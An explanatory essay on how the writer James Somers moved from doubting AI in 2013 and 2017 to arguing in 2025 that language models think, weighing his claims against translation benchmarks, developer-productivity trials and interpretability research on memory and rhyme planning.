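# How James Somers's views on machine intelligence shifted from 2013 to 2025

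## What did Somers doubt about AI in 2013 and 2017?

James Somers is a New York writer and programmer who has covered artificial intelligence for *The Atlantic*, *MIT Technology Review* and *The New Yorker*. In 2013 and 2017, Somers argued that the leading AI methods had little to do with understanding. In 2023, Somers described OpenAI's GPT-4 system taking over much of a programmer's craft. In 2025, Somers argued that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do think but have no conscious experience.

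Much of the early skepticism came from Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who won the Pulitzer Prize in 1980 for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that a mathematical system can make statements about itself, and in the book Hofstadter traced consciousness to a similar loop of self-reference. The book drew many students into AI, but Hofstadter moved away from the field, and by 2013 he had not attended an AI conference in 30 years.

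### Programs without a theory of thought

In *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, a profile for the November issue of *The Atlantic*, Somers (2013) contrasted Hofstadter's research with the AI industry that had developed without him.

Hofstadter holds that the basic mental act is "seeing as", which means recognizing a thing or a situation as an instance of something familiar, such as some lines as an A, a hunk of wood as a table, or a friend's pouting as sour grapes. He thinks conversation works the same way. One person tells a story, and the listener drops the surface details, keeps the gist and comes up with another story that shares it. Hofstadter calls this analogy. He was not interested in programs that got their results another way. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Hofstadter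 said nobody learned from the victory how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

At Indiana, Hofstadter's Fluid Analogies Research Group wrote programs meant to model the steps by which people think. Each program took a graduate student five to nine years. They all descended from Jumbo, a program that worked on the jumbled words in newspaper puzzles, which Hofstadter spent two years building in the early 1980s. When he solved such puzzles himself, he had felt the letters cluster and separate on their own. So he gave Jumbo many small processes, which he compared to enzymes in a cell. Some joined letters (g and h into gh), some rearranged them, and others broke clusters up. The mix of processes shifted as the jumble changed.

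Somers took four minutes to write a program that solves the same puzzles by trying every arrangement of the letters until it finds a word in the dictionary. Six different letters have only 720 arrangements, which a computer can check almost instantly, but no person solves a jumble that way. Even years of studying the program would teach someone nothing about how people solve these puzzles. Much of the profile's argument rests on this difference between doing a task and explaining how a mind does it.

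Somers grouped the AI that was making money in 2013 with the four-minute solver. His main example was machine translation. Programmers had tried for years to turn the expertise of linguists and translators into rules, and had failed because every rule of language has exceptions. In 1988 IBM began a project named Candide that used statistical AI, or machine learning, instead. This method builds a system by adjusting its settings to fit many examples, rather than by writing down rules or modelling how people think.

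Somers asks the reader to imagine a box with thousands of knobs. One knob might set how many French words an English word should yield on average, and another might set the probability that one particular word follows another. At first the box produces French words more or less at random. The developers feed in an English sentence, compare the output with a correct French translation they already have, and turn the knobs to shrink the difference. They then repeat this with the next pair. Candide had 2.2 million pairs of sentences, mostly from Canadian parliamentary debates. After enough rounds, the box could give reasonable translations of new sentences without anyone needing to know why each knob was set as it was.

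It was surprising that Candide worked, because accurate translation had seemed impossible without comprehension of the text, as team member Adam Berger recalled. Google Translate used the same principles in 2013 with far more data, and Josh Estelle, an engineer there, told Somers that a simple algorithm which fails on 10,000 examples starts to work on 10 billion. The Google Translate team didn't need speakers of most of the languages it handled. Somers accepted all this but wrote that although Google Translate captured the products of human intelligence, "it isn't intelligent itself." Somers compared it to an enormous Rosetta Stone because it held the writing of minds once at work.

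Somers attributed to Hofstadter the harsher view that systems like Siri and the quiz-playing computer Watson have very little to do with intelligence. He also presented the opposing argument. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook dominates the field, point out that inventors achieved flight once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Somers called this argument compelling but objected that it depends on what people want. If they want a search engine that understands them as a person would, its builders may have to find out how people understand.

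Somers then wrote that it "seems unlikely" that 1 trillion documents instead of 10 billion would suddenly bring Google Translate to the level of a human translator. He had the same doubt about search, image recognition, question-answering, planning, reading, writing and design. Norvig, then a research director at Google, gave this view some support when he told Somers that more data still improved Google's systems, but by less than before.

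Candide's builders deliberately avoided the question of understanding. That is good evidence about their intentions, but it leaves open what a machine with many more parameters might come to represent after enough examples. The profile never really addresses that question.

Somers also had doubts about Hofstadter. When Hofstadter mused that people might one day discover he had got there first, Somers remarked that this sounded like "the self-soothing of the guy who lost". He called the Indiana programs "almost ostentatiously impractical" and noted that they did nothing better than a human. At a round-table with his students, Hofstadter rarely seemed to change his mind and seemed to like the most admiring replies best. Somers thought Hofstadter had held himself above the field's arguments and so no longer had a part in them. Russell and Bob French, a former student of Hofstadter's, likewise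 said that scientists have to fight for their ideas. Still, Somers was tempted to ask whether the best ideas in AI were "yellowing in a drawer in Bloomington".

### Neural networks and one old idea

The profile barely touched deep learning, the branch of statistical AI then on the rise, which uses neural networks of many layers. Somers gave half a sentence to Google projects inspired by the biology of the brain, and a reviewer at the psychology blog Mind Hacks wondered in *Hofstadter's digital thoughts* (2013) what Hofstadter made of deep learning. Somers addressed it directly in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), after visiting Toronto to meet Geoffrey Hinton, the researcher most responsible for it.

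A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit holds a number, which Somers calls its excitement. Each connection also has a number, its weight, which sets how much excitement passes along it. Somers's example is a network that reports whether a picture contains a hot dog. For a black-and-white image 100 pixels wide and 100 tall, the bottom layer has 10,000 units, one for the brightness of each pixel. The next few layers have several thousand units each, and the top layer has just two, "hot dog" and "not hot dog". If the second layer has 3,000 units and each connects to every pixel, the first step alone involves 30 million weights, too many for a programmer to set by hand.

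So they start out random. The trainer shows the network a picture with a known label, say a piano, and excitement spreads up through the layers until the top two units have values. For a piano the "hot dog" unit ought to read zero and the other one high. Suppose it comes out wrong. Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how much each connection contributed to the error, so that each can be corrected:

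1. At the top, it measures how far the two units are from the values they should have had.
2. It goes to the connections leading into those units and computes each one's share of the error.
3. It repeats this for the next layer down, and the next, until it reaches the connections from the pixels.
4. It shifts every weight in the direction that best reduces the error overall.

The process then repeats with another picture, in a loop much like Candide's, with a systematic rule for turning the knobs. After millions of pictures, the network becomes fairly good at spotting hot dogs. It also organizes itself in a way that nobody programmed. Units in the first layer may respond to edges, and units in successively higher layers to corners, shapes, and eventually something like "open bun".

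Text gave MIT Technology Review's readers a stranger case. A word vector is a list of numbers that places a word in a space where words used in similar ways lie close together. A network can produce such lists from the text of Wikipedia if its training gives similar coordinates to words that appear near one another on the page. "Insane" then lands close to "unhinged". Directions in the space also carry meaning. Take the vector for Paris and subtract the vector for France, and what is left is roughly the step from a country to its capital. Add that step to Italy:

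Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome

Nobody had told the network about capitals. "It's shocking," Hinton said. He believes that the brain does something similar, and that a thought is a big pattern of neural activity, which a mathematician can write as a vector. Somers attributed this view to Hinton and described a "reality distortion field" around him. But Somers also wrote, in his own voice, that neural networks "seem able to build representations of ideas". This goes well beyond the Rosetta Stone of 2013. It also bears directly on the gap in the earlier argument, because the networks formed these representations from examples, without being given a theory of the mind.

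Somers then took most of it back. A program that correctly captioned a pile of doughnuts on a table also captioned a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. Changing one pixel, or adding visual noise too faint for a person to notice, could make an image recognizer fail. Self-driving cars could fail in unfamiliar conditions, and machines had trouble with sentences that require common sense. Somers concluded that neural networks were "just thoughtless fuzzy pattern recognizers".

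Somers also complained about how much data deep learning needs. He wrote in MIT Technology Review that a deep-learning system might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs, while a two-year-old needs to see only one. The child was the daughter of Eyal Dechter, who was defending a dissertation at MIT on how a computer might reuse what it has already learned to learn new tasks quickly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the child has spent two years looking at the world before she sees her first hot dog and the network starts from random numbers, but the two do differ in how much they can do with a new example.

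Somers worried most that deep learning relied on an old method. He argued that by 2017 AI was deep learning and deep learning was backpropagation, which Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had described in a 1986 paper. Jon Cohen, a psychologist at Princeton, agreed that all of deep learning rests on backpropagation. David Duvenaud, a colleague of Hinton's at Toronto, compared the field to bridge-building before physics, when people copied whatever had stayed up. Hinton complained that most conferences consisted of minor variations. Somers thought that if researchers had already got nearly everything they could out of backpropagation, progress might flatten out, and AI might be at the end of a revolution rather than the beginning.

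Somers hedged that forecast himself, but the people in the article were often blunter. Dechter thought computers were nowhere near replacing lawyers, because lawyers read and talk to people. Dechter's supervisor, Joshua Tenenbaum, expected the problems Dechter was working on to take "many, many generations".

The age of backpropagation is weak evidence for a plateau, and the history that MIT Technology Review printed alongside it suggests the opposite. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that networks with only two layers could do very little, and most researchers gave up on the idea. Backpropagation made deeper networks trainable in 1986, but computers took another 26 years to become fast enough. In 2012, Hinton and two students used it to beat the best existing image-recognition systems. An old technique had gone from marginal to dominant mainly because computers improved,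 and nothing in the article rules out that happening again. The 2012 result also came a year before the *Atlantic* profile, so Somers's first skeptical article was already a little behind the field when it appeared.

### How the forecasts turned out

The prediction about translation is easier to check, because researchers regularly have people grade machine translations alongside human ones. The main contest is held at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on 16 language pairs, using texts partly chosen for difficulty. For most pairs, annotators marked each error and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Professional translators also translated the texts for 15 of the pairs, and their versions reached the top group in only six.

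Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. It is a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It led or tied the other machines in 14 language pairs, and in 10 of those it matched or beat the human translation. From English into Russian it scored 83.4 against 70.5 for the human translation, and into Czech 88.7 against 84.5. Human translations scored clearly higher in Icelandic, at 87.5 against 77.6, and led by smaller margins in Estonian and Japanese.

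These figures need some discounting. Kocmi and colleagues caution that their human translations may contain errors and did not go through the editing that a published literary translation gets. Annotators may also simply prefer a certain style. Speed is a further problem. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional translators re-grade English–Russian translations from the 2024 contest. They took a median of about six minutes over each passage, where the original graders had taken 34 seconds, and found seven times as many errors. On an average of accuracy and fluency the human translation and the best machine came out virtually tied, at 83.94 and 83.87. Two machines beat the human on a weighted count of errors. The machines, they conclude, may have passed people in accuracy while still lagging in fluency. (Most of the team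 works for Yandex, whose own translation system was among those graded and came fifth on the averaged score.)

Google Translate, the product Somers named, does much worse on hard material. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that contributors designed to defeat current systems, each with rules for checking the known pitfalls. On the subset used for scoring, Google Translate passed between 1 and 4 percent, depending on which model did the checking, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37 to 44 percent. Human raters who graded a sample without seeing the rules gave the human translations 81.4, Gemini 77.0 and Google Translate 39.4. An example was included only if most of the systems shown to its contributor, among them Google Translate, failed on it, so the scores reflect Google Translate's weak spots and are a poor guide to how it handles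 an ordinary email or menu.

Somers's literal prediction, about what a hundredfold more text would do for the Google Translate of 2013, is now nearly untestable because Google changed the system as well as adding text. In December 2025 the company brought Gemini into Google Translate, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December* (2025). The change began in the United States and India, for translation between English and just under 20 other languages, according to Engadget's *Google Translate is now better at translating slang terms and idioms*. But Somers meant the forecast more broadly, as a claim that learning from examples would stall short of human performance unless somebody first worked out how people understand. That claim has failed for translation between several major languages, where learning from examples reached human performance without anyone first finishing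 Hofstadter's project.

Somers's 2017 forecast was wrong in a different way. He was right that AI depended on backpropagation, and today's large language models still learn by it, but progress did not plateau as he suspected it would. In June 2017, three months before his article appeared, researchers at Google had published the Transformer, a new neural network design suited to training on enormous amounts of text. Large language models grew out of that design. Gemini's translations also depend on backpropagation, the technique Somers suspected was nearly used up.

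Some of Somers's specific complaints have held up better than his forecast. Zouhar and colleagues include an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all put it into Czech with a word for female nurses, the kind of common-sense mistake Somers had in mind in 2017. When the researchers showed language models the checking rules along with the text, the average pass rate rose from 7.2 to 89.8 percent. A large rise was to be expected, because many of the rules nearly give away the answer. Even so, the models could usually write the right sentence once somebody had pointed out the difficulty, which they tended to miss otherwise. Noticing what kind of situation one is in comes close to what Hofstadter meant by "seeing as".

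## What experiences changed Somers's mind?

Between the 2017 article and the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Somers grew more impressed with AI without changing his view of what it was. *How the Artificial-Intelligence Program AlphaZero Mastered Its Games* (Somers, 2018) describes a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. A neural network estimated which moves were promising, a search explored where those moves led, and the program used the results of finished games to correct the network. The chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and after four hours it was beating the world's best chess engine. Somers thought it had something resembling intuition. But he added that playing chess like a human "isn't the same thing as thinking about chess like a human", and wondered whether chess might be more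 like moving earth, a job people don't mind losing to a machine. He had reported much the same objection to Deep Blue in 2013.

Somers's *The Science of Mind Reading* (2021) describes how neuroscientists had borrowed from machine learning the idea that thoughts are points in a "meaning space", and were using it to interpret brain scans. One lab could tell from the scans alone which interpretation of an ambiguous J. D. Salinger story a reader favored. Somers also called word vectors "eerily accurate". In 2017 he had kept some distance from Hinton's belief that a thought is a vector, but four years later he was reporting that a branch of neuroscience used a similar idea in its work. He wasn't yet saying that machines think, though the idea had probably become easier for him to accept.

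### The crossword project

In November 2023 *The New Yorker* published Somers's *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft*, titled *Begin End* (2023) in print. That summer Somers and his friend Ben were trying to write a program that could make a crossword puzzle without human help. Ben had only brief professional coding experience, about 20 years out of date. Somers had therefore done the serious programming on earlier projects, but this time Ben had a GPT-4 subscription.

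Somers and Ben once needed a command to print 100 random lines from a dictionary file. While Somers searched the web and made false starts, Ben described the command to GPT-4 and got code that ran perfectly. Somers dismissed this because he thought everybody looked up commands like that. A few days later, Ben wanted an iPhone app for rating words. Somers had tried to make iPhone apps before, but had never got one more than half working. The next morning, he found a finished app in his inbox. Ben had made it in a few hours, with GPT-4 doing most of the work.

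Meanwhile, Somers was avoiding chatbots at work. He enjoyed programming and liked to feel useful, and he worried that AI would take away both the puzzles and the credit for solving them. He recalled happily spending an afternoon working out how to make a table header span several columns, even though the result was dull.

Somers tested GPT-4 through Ben, suggesting prompts but declining to type. Ben had it build a version of Snake, the game on old Nokia phones, and then asked it to show players who lost how far they had strayed from the most efficient route. GPT-4 made the change in about ten seconds, and Somers was not sure he could have done it himself.

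Somers gave in and used GPT-4 when he was building a search tool at work and wanted to highlight the parts of a query that matched each result. GPT-4 failed at first because he asked for too much at once. He started over several times with smaller requests, until he had broken the job into exact sub-problems that he could describe without mentioning search or highlighting. GPT-4 could solve those, and after that he saw uses for it everywhere. When he had it turn the crossword program's ugly output into a web page, he did little of the thinking he had once believed coding consisted of.

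Somers still thought GPT-4 alone was a worse programmer than he was. Ben was much worse, but Ben with GPT-4 was "a dangerous thing". Somers's wife was about to have their first child, and he thought that by the time the child could type, coding might have faded as a valuable skill. Writing in a programming language by hand might come to seem as ridiculous as punching binary instructions into cards. He still felt secure in his own job, because cheaper software would mean more of it and somebody would have to decide what was worth building. The programmer Simon Willison called the essay nuanced and mostly agreed with it (Willison, 2023).

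In 2018 Somers wrote about the grief of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo, and in a 2023 essay he compared himself to Sedol. But the 2023 essay is about skill and work, and what happens to people who have spent their lives on a craft. Somers does not claim in it that GPT-4 thinks or mention Hofstadter, and everything he writes there is consistent with his 2017 position.

### A "swift" conversion

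Two years later, in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, Somers (2025) attributed his change of mind to his experience at work. He had once taken comfort in thinking that AI had little to do with real intelligence, and had even celebrated its failures, "rooting for the home team". Then he began using it as a programmer because he feared falling behind.

Somers says he changed his mind quickly. At first he asked models things he would otherwise have looked up. Then he gave them small, self-contained problems, and eventually the kind of work he had trained his whole career to do. He watched them take in the details of thousands of lines of code in seconds, find subtle bugs and build complicated new features. His employer moved him to a growing team that builds AI tools and looks for better ways to use them. The models still made amateur mistakes and sometimes got stuck in loops, but he says they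 let him do in an evening what used to take a month. He also made two iPhone apps without knowing how to make one, which had startled him when Ben did it.

The 2023 essay makes this account more credible, because Somers wrote it while the early steps were happening and it describes most of them the same way. The motives differ slightly. In the 2023 essay, he gave in because he was impatient one afternoon and had seen what Ben could do, while the fear of falling behind appears only in the later account. People often tidy up their reasons in retrospect, and both motives could be true.

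Somers also discloses that his employer, a trading firm, has several investments in and partnerships with AI companies, including Anthropic. The firm stands to gain if people think well of AI, and his own position there now depends partly on the tools being good. These interests matter more for the 2025 essay's theoretical case, which draws on Anthropic's research, than for his story about work. His enthusiasm in 2023 was mixed with much regret, and he called that year's essay a kind of eulogy, which someone promoting a product is unlikely to do.

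### How much faster?

Programmers are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The best evidence is a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

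The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Over 246 tasks, AI increased their time by 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

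Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from this. Their developers knew their projects well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Small new projects and unfamiliar code could well go faster with AI, and the iPhone apps were small and unfamiliar. *One Developer Is All You Need*, a 2026 case study, cites a larger trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which found an average gain of 26 percent, mostly among junior staff. Somers's "real work" at the trading firm may have been closer to what METR tested, though he had newer models when he wrote in late 2025.

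METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI (interval −38 to +9 percent), and new recruits took 4 percent less (−15 to +9 percent). Both intervals include zero. A bigger problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It therefore calls the results very weak evidence about the size of any gain and thinks they probably understate it. It still thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

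Even so, a month's work in an evening is an extraordinary claim. If a month means 20 eight-hour days and an evening means four hours, Somers was working 40 times as fast. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, and the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't need. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

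METR (2026) also used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Somers's account probably reflects his most productive evenings.

His change of mind doesn't depend on the multiplier, because he was impressed that the models could do the work at all. A programmer can check that by running the program. Even a developer who loses time to an AI tool may see it write correct code. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in projects from their own trial, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often build the core of what a task required, though it left out tests and documentation.

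### Coding agents in late 2026

The models Somers wrote about are now well behind the leading ones. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

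METR updated its measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Companies have changed how they write software as well. Google says AI generates 75 percent of its new code, which engineers then approve (cited in *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 research review). At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week that contain no human-written code. METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,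 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Somers had expected coding to last only until his child could type, and the child is now about three.

Agents do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

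### Does writing good code take understanding?

Somers's AlphaZero article contains one reason to doubt that a model's skill at code is evidence of broader understanding. Chess suits machines because a program can play millions of games and always find out who won. Somers notes in 2025 that code has a similar advantage, because a computer can often check whether a program works. Developers can therefore train a model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that pass. Newsroom America credits this method with the recent gains in coding and mathematics. A model may therefore get good at code much as AlphaZero got good at chess.

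The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes the doubt further in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. When a person does one thing well, we credit them with understanding because we can usually expect them to do similar things well. But an AI model can excel at one problem and fail at another that looks nearly the same. For example, an arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis includes the detail that five of them were a bit smaller than average. This doesn't affect the answer, but researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. Those models are old now, but the gap METR found between week-long coding tasks and tasks that call for judgment is a more recent example of the same unevenness.

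A programming request, though, is much less tidy than a chess position. People say what they want in ordinary language and leave most of it out. To make Ben's change to Snake, GPT-4 had to connect a loose phrase about straying from the best route to how that game stored its board and moves. Finding a subtle bug means noticing that the code does something its author didn't intend. If a new colleague could do these things repeatedly in unfamiliar programs, people would readily say that the colleague understood code. Somers asks how convincing the illusion of understanding has to become before people stop calling it an illusion. He also recalls a boss who said that a job interview should look for strengths rather than the absence of weaknesses.

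The 2023 evidence is weaker on this point than the later evidence. In the search-highlighting episode, Somers did much of the understanding himself, because he had to break the problem into pieces before GPT-4 could solve any of them. An agent that finishes a week-long task has to break it down mostly on its own.

Mitchell's argument is a good reason not to infer from the code a model writes that it understands kiwis, or people. It is a weaker reason to deny that the model understands code, because it keeps succeeding on programs it hasn't seen before. Human experts' abilities are often uneven too, though less strangely so. The experience Somers describes therefore supports the belief that these models understand something. It can't show that they think anything like humans do, because at work he mostly saw results, and the word-puzzle solver he wrote in four minutes in 2013 also got the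 right results. To show that, he needed an argument about what happens inside the models.

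## On what grounds did Somers argue in 2025 that language models think?

In *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, which *The New Yorker* published in November 2025, Somers mostly uses "thinking" to mean understanding, or having a grasp of what's going on. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Understanding is compression, which means storing data in less space by capturing its regularities. Somers takes the idea from *What Is Thought?* (2003) by Eric Baum, a machine-learning researcher. If someone plots people's shoe sizes against their heights, a line of best fit sums up the points and predicts where new ones will fall. Somers thinks the brain's neocortex does something similar with experience.
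2. Training makes a language model compress. In next-token prediction, the model guesses the next word or piece of a word, and each wrong guess changes the connections in its network. Somers says that the open model DeepSeek takes up one six-hundredth of the space of its training text.
3. The compressed model works as a "seeing as" machine. When a friend of Somers photographed a maze of pipes at a playground, ChatGPT recognized an irrigation system and pointed him to the valve that turned on the sprinkler. Somers says the model had turned the photo and the question into a vector, which served as an address for calling up related ideas.
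4. This resembles a theory of human memory. The cognitive scientist Pentti Kanerva set out the theory in *Sparse Distributed Memory* (1988), which Hofstadter admired, and the mathematics of the Transformer comes close to it.
5. Models also combine the things they call up. Researchers at Anthropic found that its model Claude settles on a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

Somers concludes that these models understand. He doesn't believe that ChatGPT has an inner life, but he thinks most understanding is unconscious anyway.

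### Compression and the blurry JPEG

The link between prediction and compression is solid, because anyone with a good predictor of text can use it to store text in less space. A word predicted with a one-in-two chance takes one bit to record, and a word predicted with a one-in-1,024 chance takes ten, so better predictions make a shorter file. DeepSeek's small size is weaker evidence, because the model keeps only an imperfect copy of its training text, and any file can be made smaller by discarding most of its contents.

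The writer Ted Chiang made a similar complaint in *The New Yorker* in early 2023, when he called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. He thought it reproduced the internet poorly, but just well enough to fool people. Somers accepts the description but thinks the compression made the models intelligent. Chiang had pointed out that the best way to compress a file of millions of worked sums is to write a calculator program, and Somers suggests that language models may be starting to do something similar.

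*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) provides some evidence of how a model does sums. It traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. The same 6-and-9 component was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next time should end in 5. It also helped Claude predict the year of a journal citation from the volume number. This is closer to Chiang's calculator than to his blurry copy, because Claude had learned a procedure it could reuse in quite different contexts.

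Still, a line of best fit compresses data on shoe sizes, and nobody would say it understands feet. If understanding is compression, it must come in degrees, and Somers doesn't say how much is enough. He relies on examples like the sprinkler to persuade readers that today's models understand a great deal.

### Kanerva's memory and the Transformer

Kanerva was interested in spaces with very many dimensions. Two random points in such a space are usually far apart, but each point has many neighbors, so a roughly correct cue can still lead to the right memory. Somers came across the connection to AI in an interview with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic. Bricken had worked it out earlier at Harvard, in a paper with Cengiz Pehlevan.

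In Kanerva's model, each memory has an address, which is a long string of zeros and ones. The distance between two addresses is the number of places where they differ. Simple artificial neurons sit at fixed addresses throughout the space. Storing a memory puts a copy into every neuron within a set distance of its address. Recalling one means reading from every neuron within that distance of the cue and averaging the contents. A memory close to the cue shares many neurons with it and so counts for more in the average. As Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, show, its weight falls off almost exponentially with distance:

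weight ≈ c₁ × exp(−c₂ × distance)

A Transformer uses an operation called attention to bring in relevant information from elsewhere in the text. Attention also takes a weighted average, and the weights depend on how similar the vector for each earlier word is to a vector that acts as the cue:

weight ∝ exp(β × similarity)

If every vector has a length of 1, distance is approximately n/2 × (1 − similarity), where n is the number of dimensions. Substituting this into Kanerva's formula gives the attention formula, for a suitable value of β.

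The match therefore requires vectors of equal length, which ordinary Transformers only roughly ensure, and the right value of β. Bricken and Pehlevan checked β in a type of Transformer that does equalize the lengths. After training on five translation tasks, it had learned β values between 10 and 25, about what a well-tuned Kanerva memory would need. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they had to infer β indirectly and got broadly similar results. Their reference values assume that the stored memories are random, but the patterns a language model learns are far from random.

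Somers's statement that Kanerva's model and the Transformer closely match is fair for attention, but attention is only part of a Transformer. Attention retrieves information from the text the Transformer is currently processing, whereas Kanerva was describing a lasting store. Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that the feed-forward layers hold the long-term memories, but the match there is looser. They also leave open how Kanerva's model could account for a Transformer's stacked layers of attention.

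Later theory supports the broader idea but gives less reason to single out Kanerva's model. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats attention as short-term memory and the feed-forward layers as long-term memory. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) describes attention as formally equivalent to recall in Hopfield networks, another family of memory models. Because attention resembles several models of memory, its resemblance to Kanerva's doesn't show that the brain uses that one.

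The brain regions in these comparisons also don't match. Somers quotes the Princeton neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen, who compares deep learning to the neocortex. Bricken and Pehlevan link Kanerva's model to the cerebellum, and say that even this link has gaps. Somers admits that he may be "too easily moved" by the convergence.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, so critics have argued that it can't plan. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise its rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

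To see where "rabbit" came from, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to single concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

The researchers then tested this in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line with a different structure that ended in "habit". When they suppressed both words and boosted "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They also boosted a planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

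This is good causal evidence, but Somers describes the result as what happens when someone asks Claude to finish a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights.

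Researchers have therefore turned to open models, with mixed results. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of them, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They altered each model's activity at the end of the first line to push it towards a different rhyme, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. One model that had ended a line with "where true joy will sing" now wrote "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that even small models plan.

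Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test by asking whether the altered line made the new rhyme easier to reach. In Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, it mostly didn't. The models carried the rhyming sound forward but wrote most of the line without preparing for the rhyming word. They did plan over very short distances. For example, features for "accountant" led the largest model to write "an" instead of "a" just before the word.

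Even much larger models may not plan at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's activity at the line break with its activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B then switched to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. The other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, hardly ever switched and instead relied on the rhyme word in the first line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar swap on small models, and the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was swapped. Jacopin considers this a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not a refutation of it.

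The evidence supports Somers's account of one version of Claude on some poems, but it doesn't show that language models in general choose a rhyme and write towards it. The difference between Gemma and Llama suggests that a model's size alone doesn't determine whether it does this.

### Familiar examples, different conclusions

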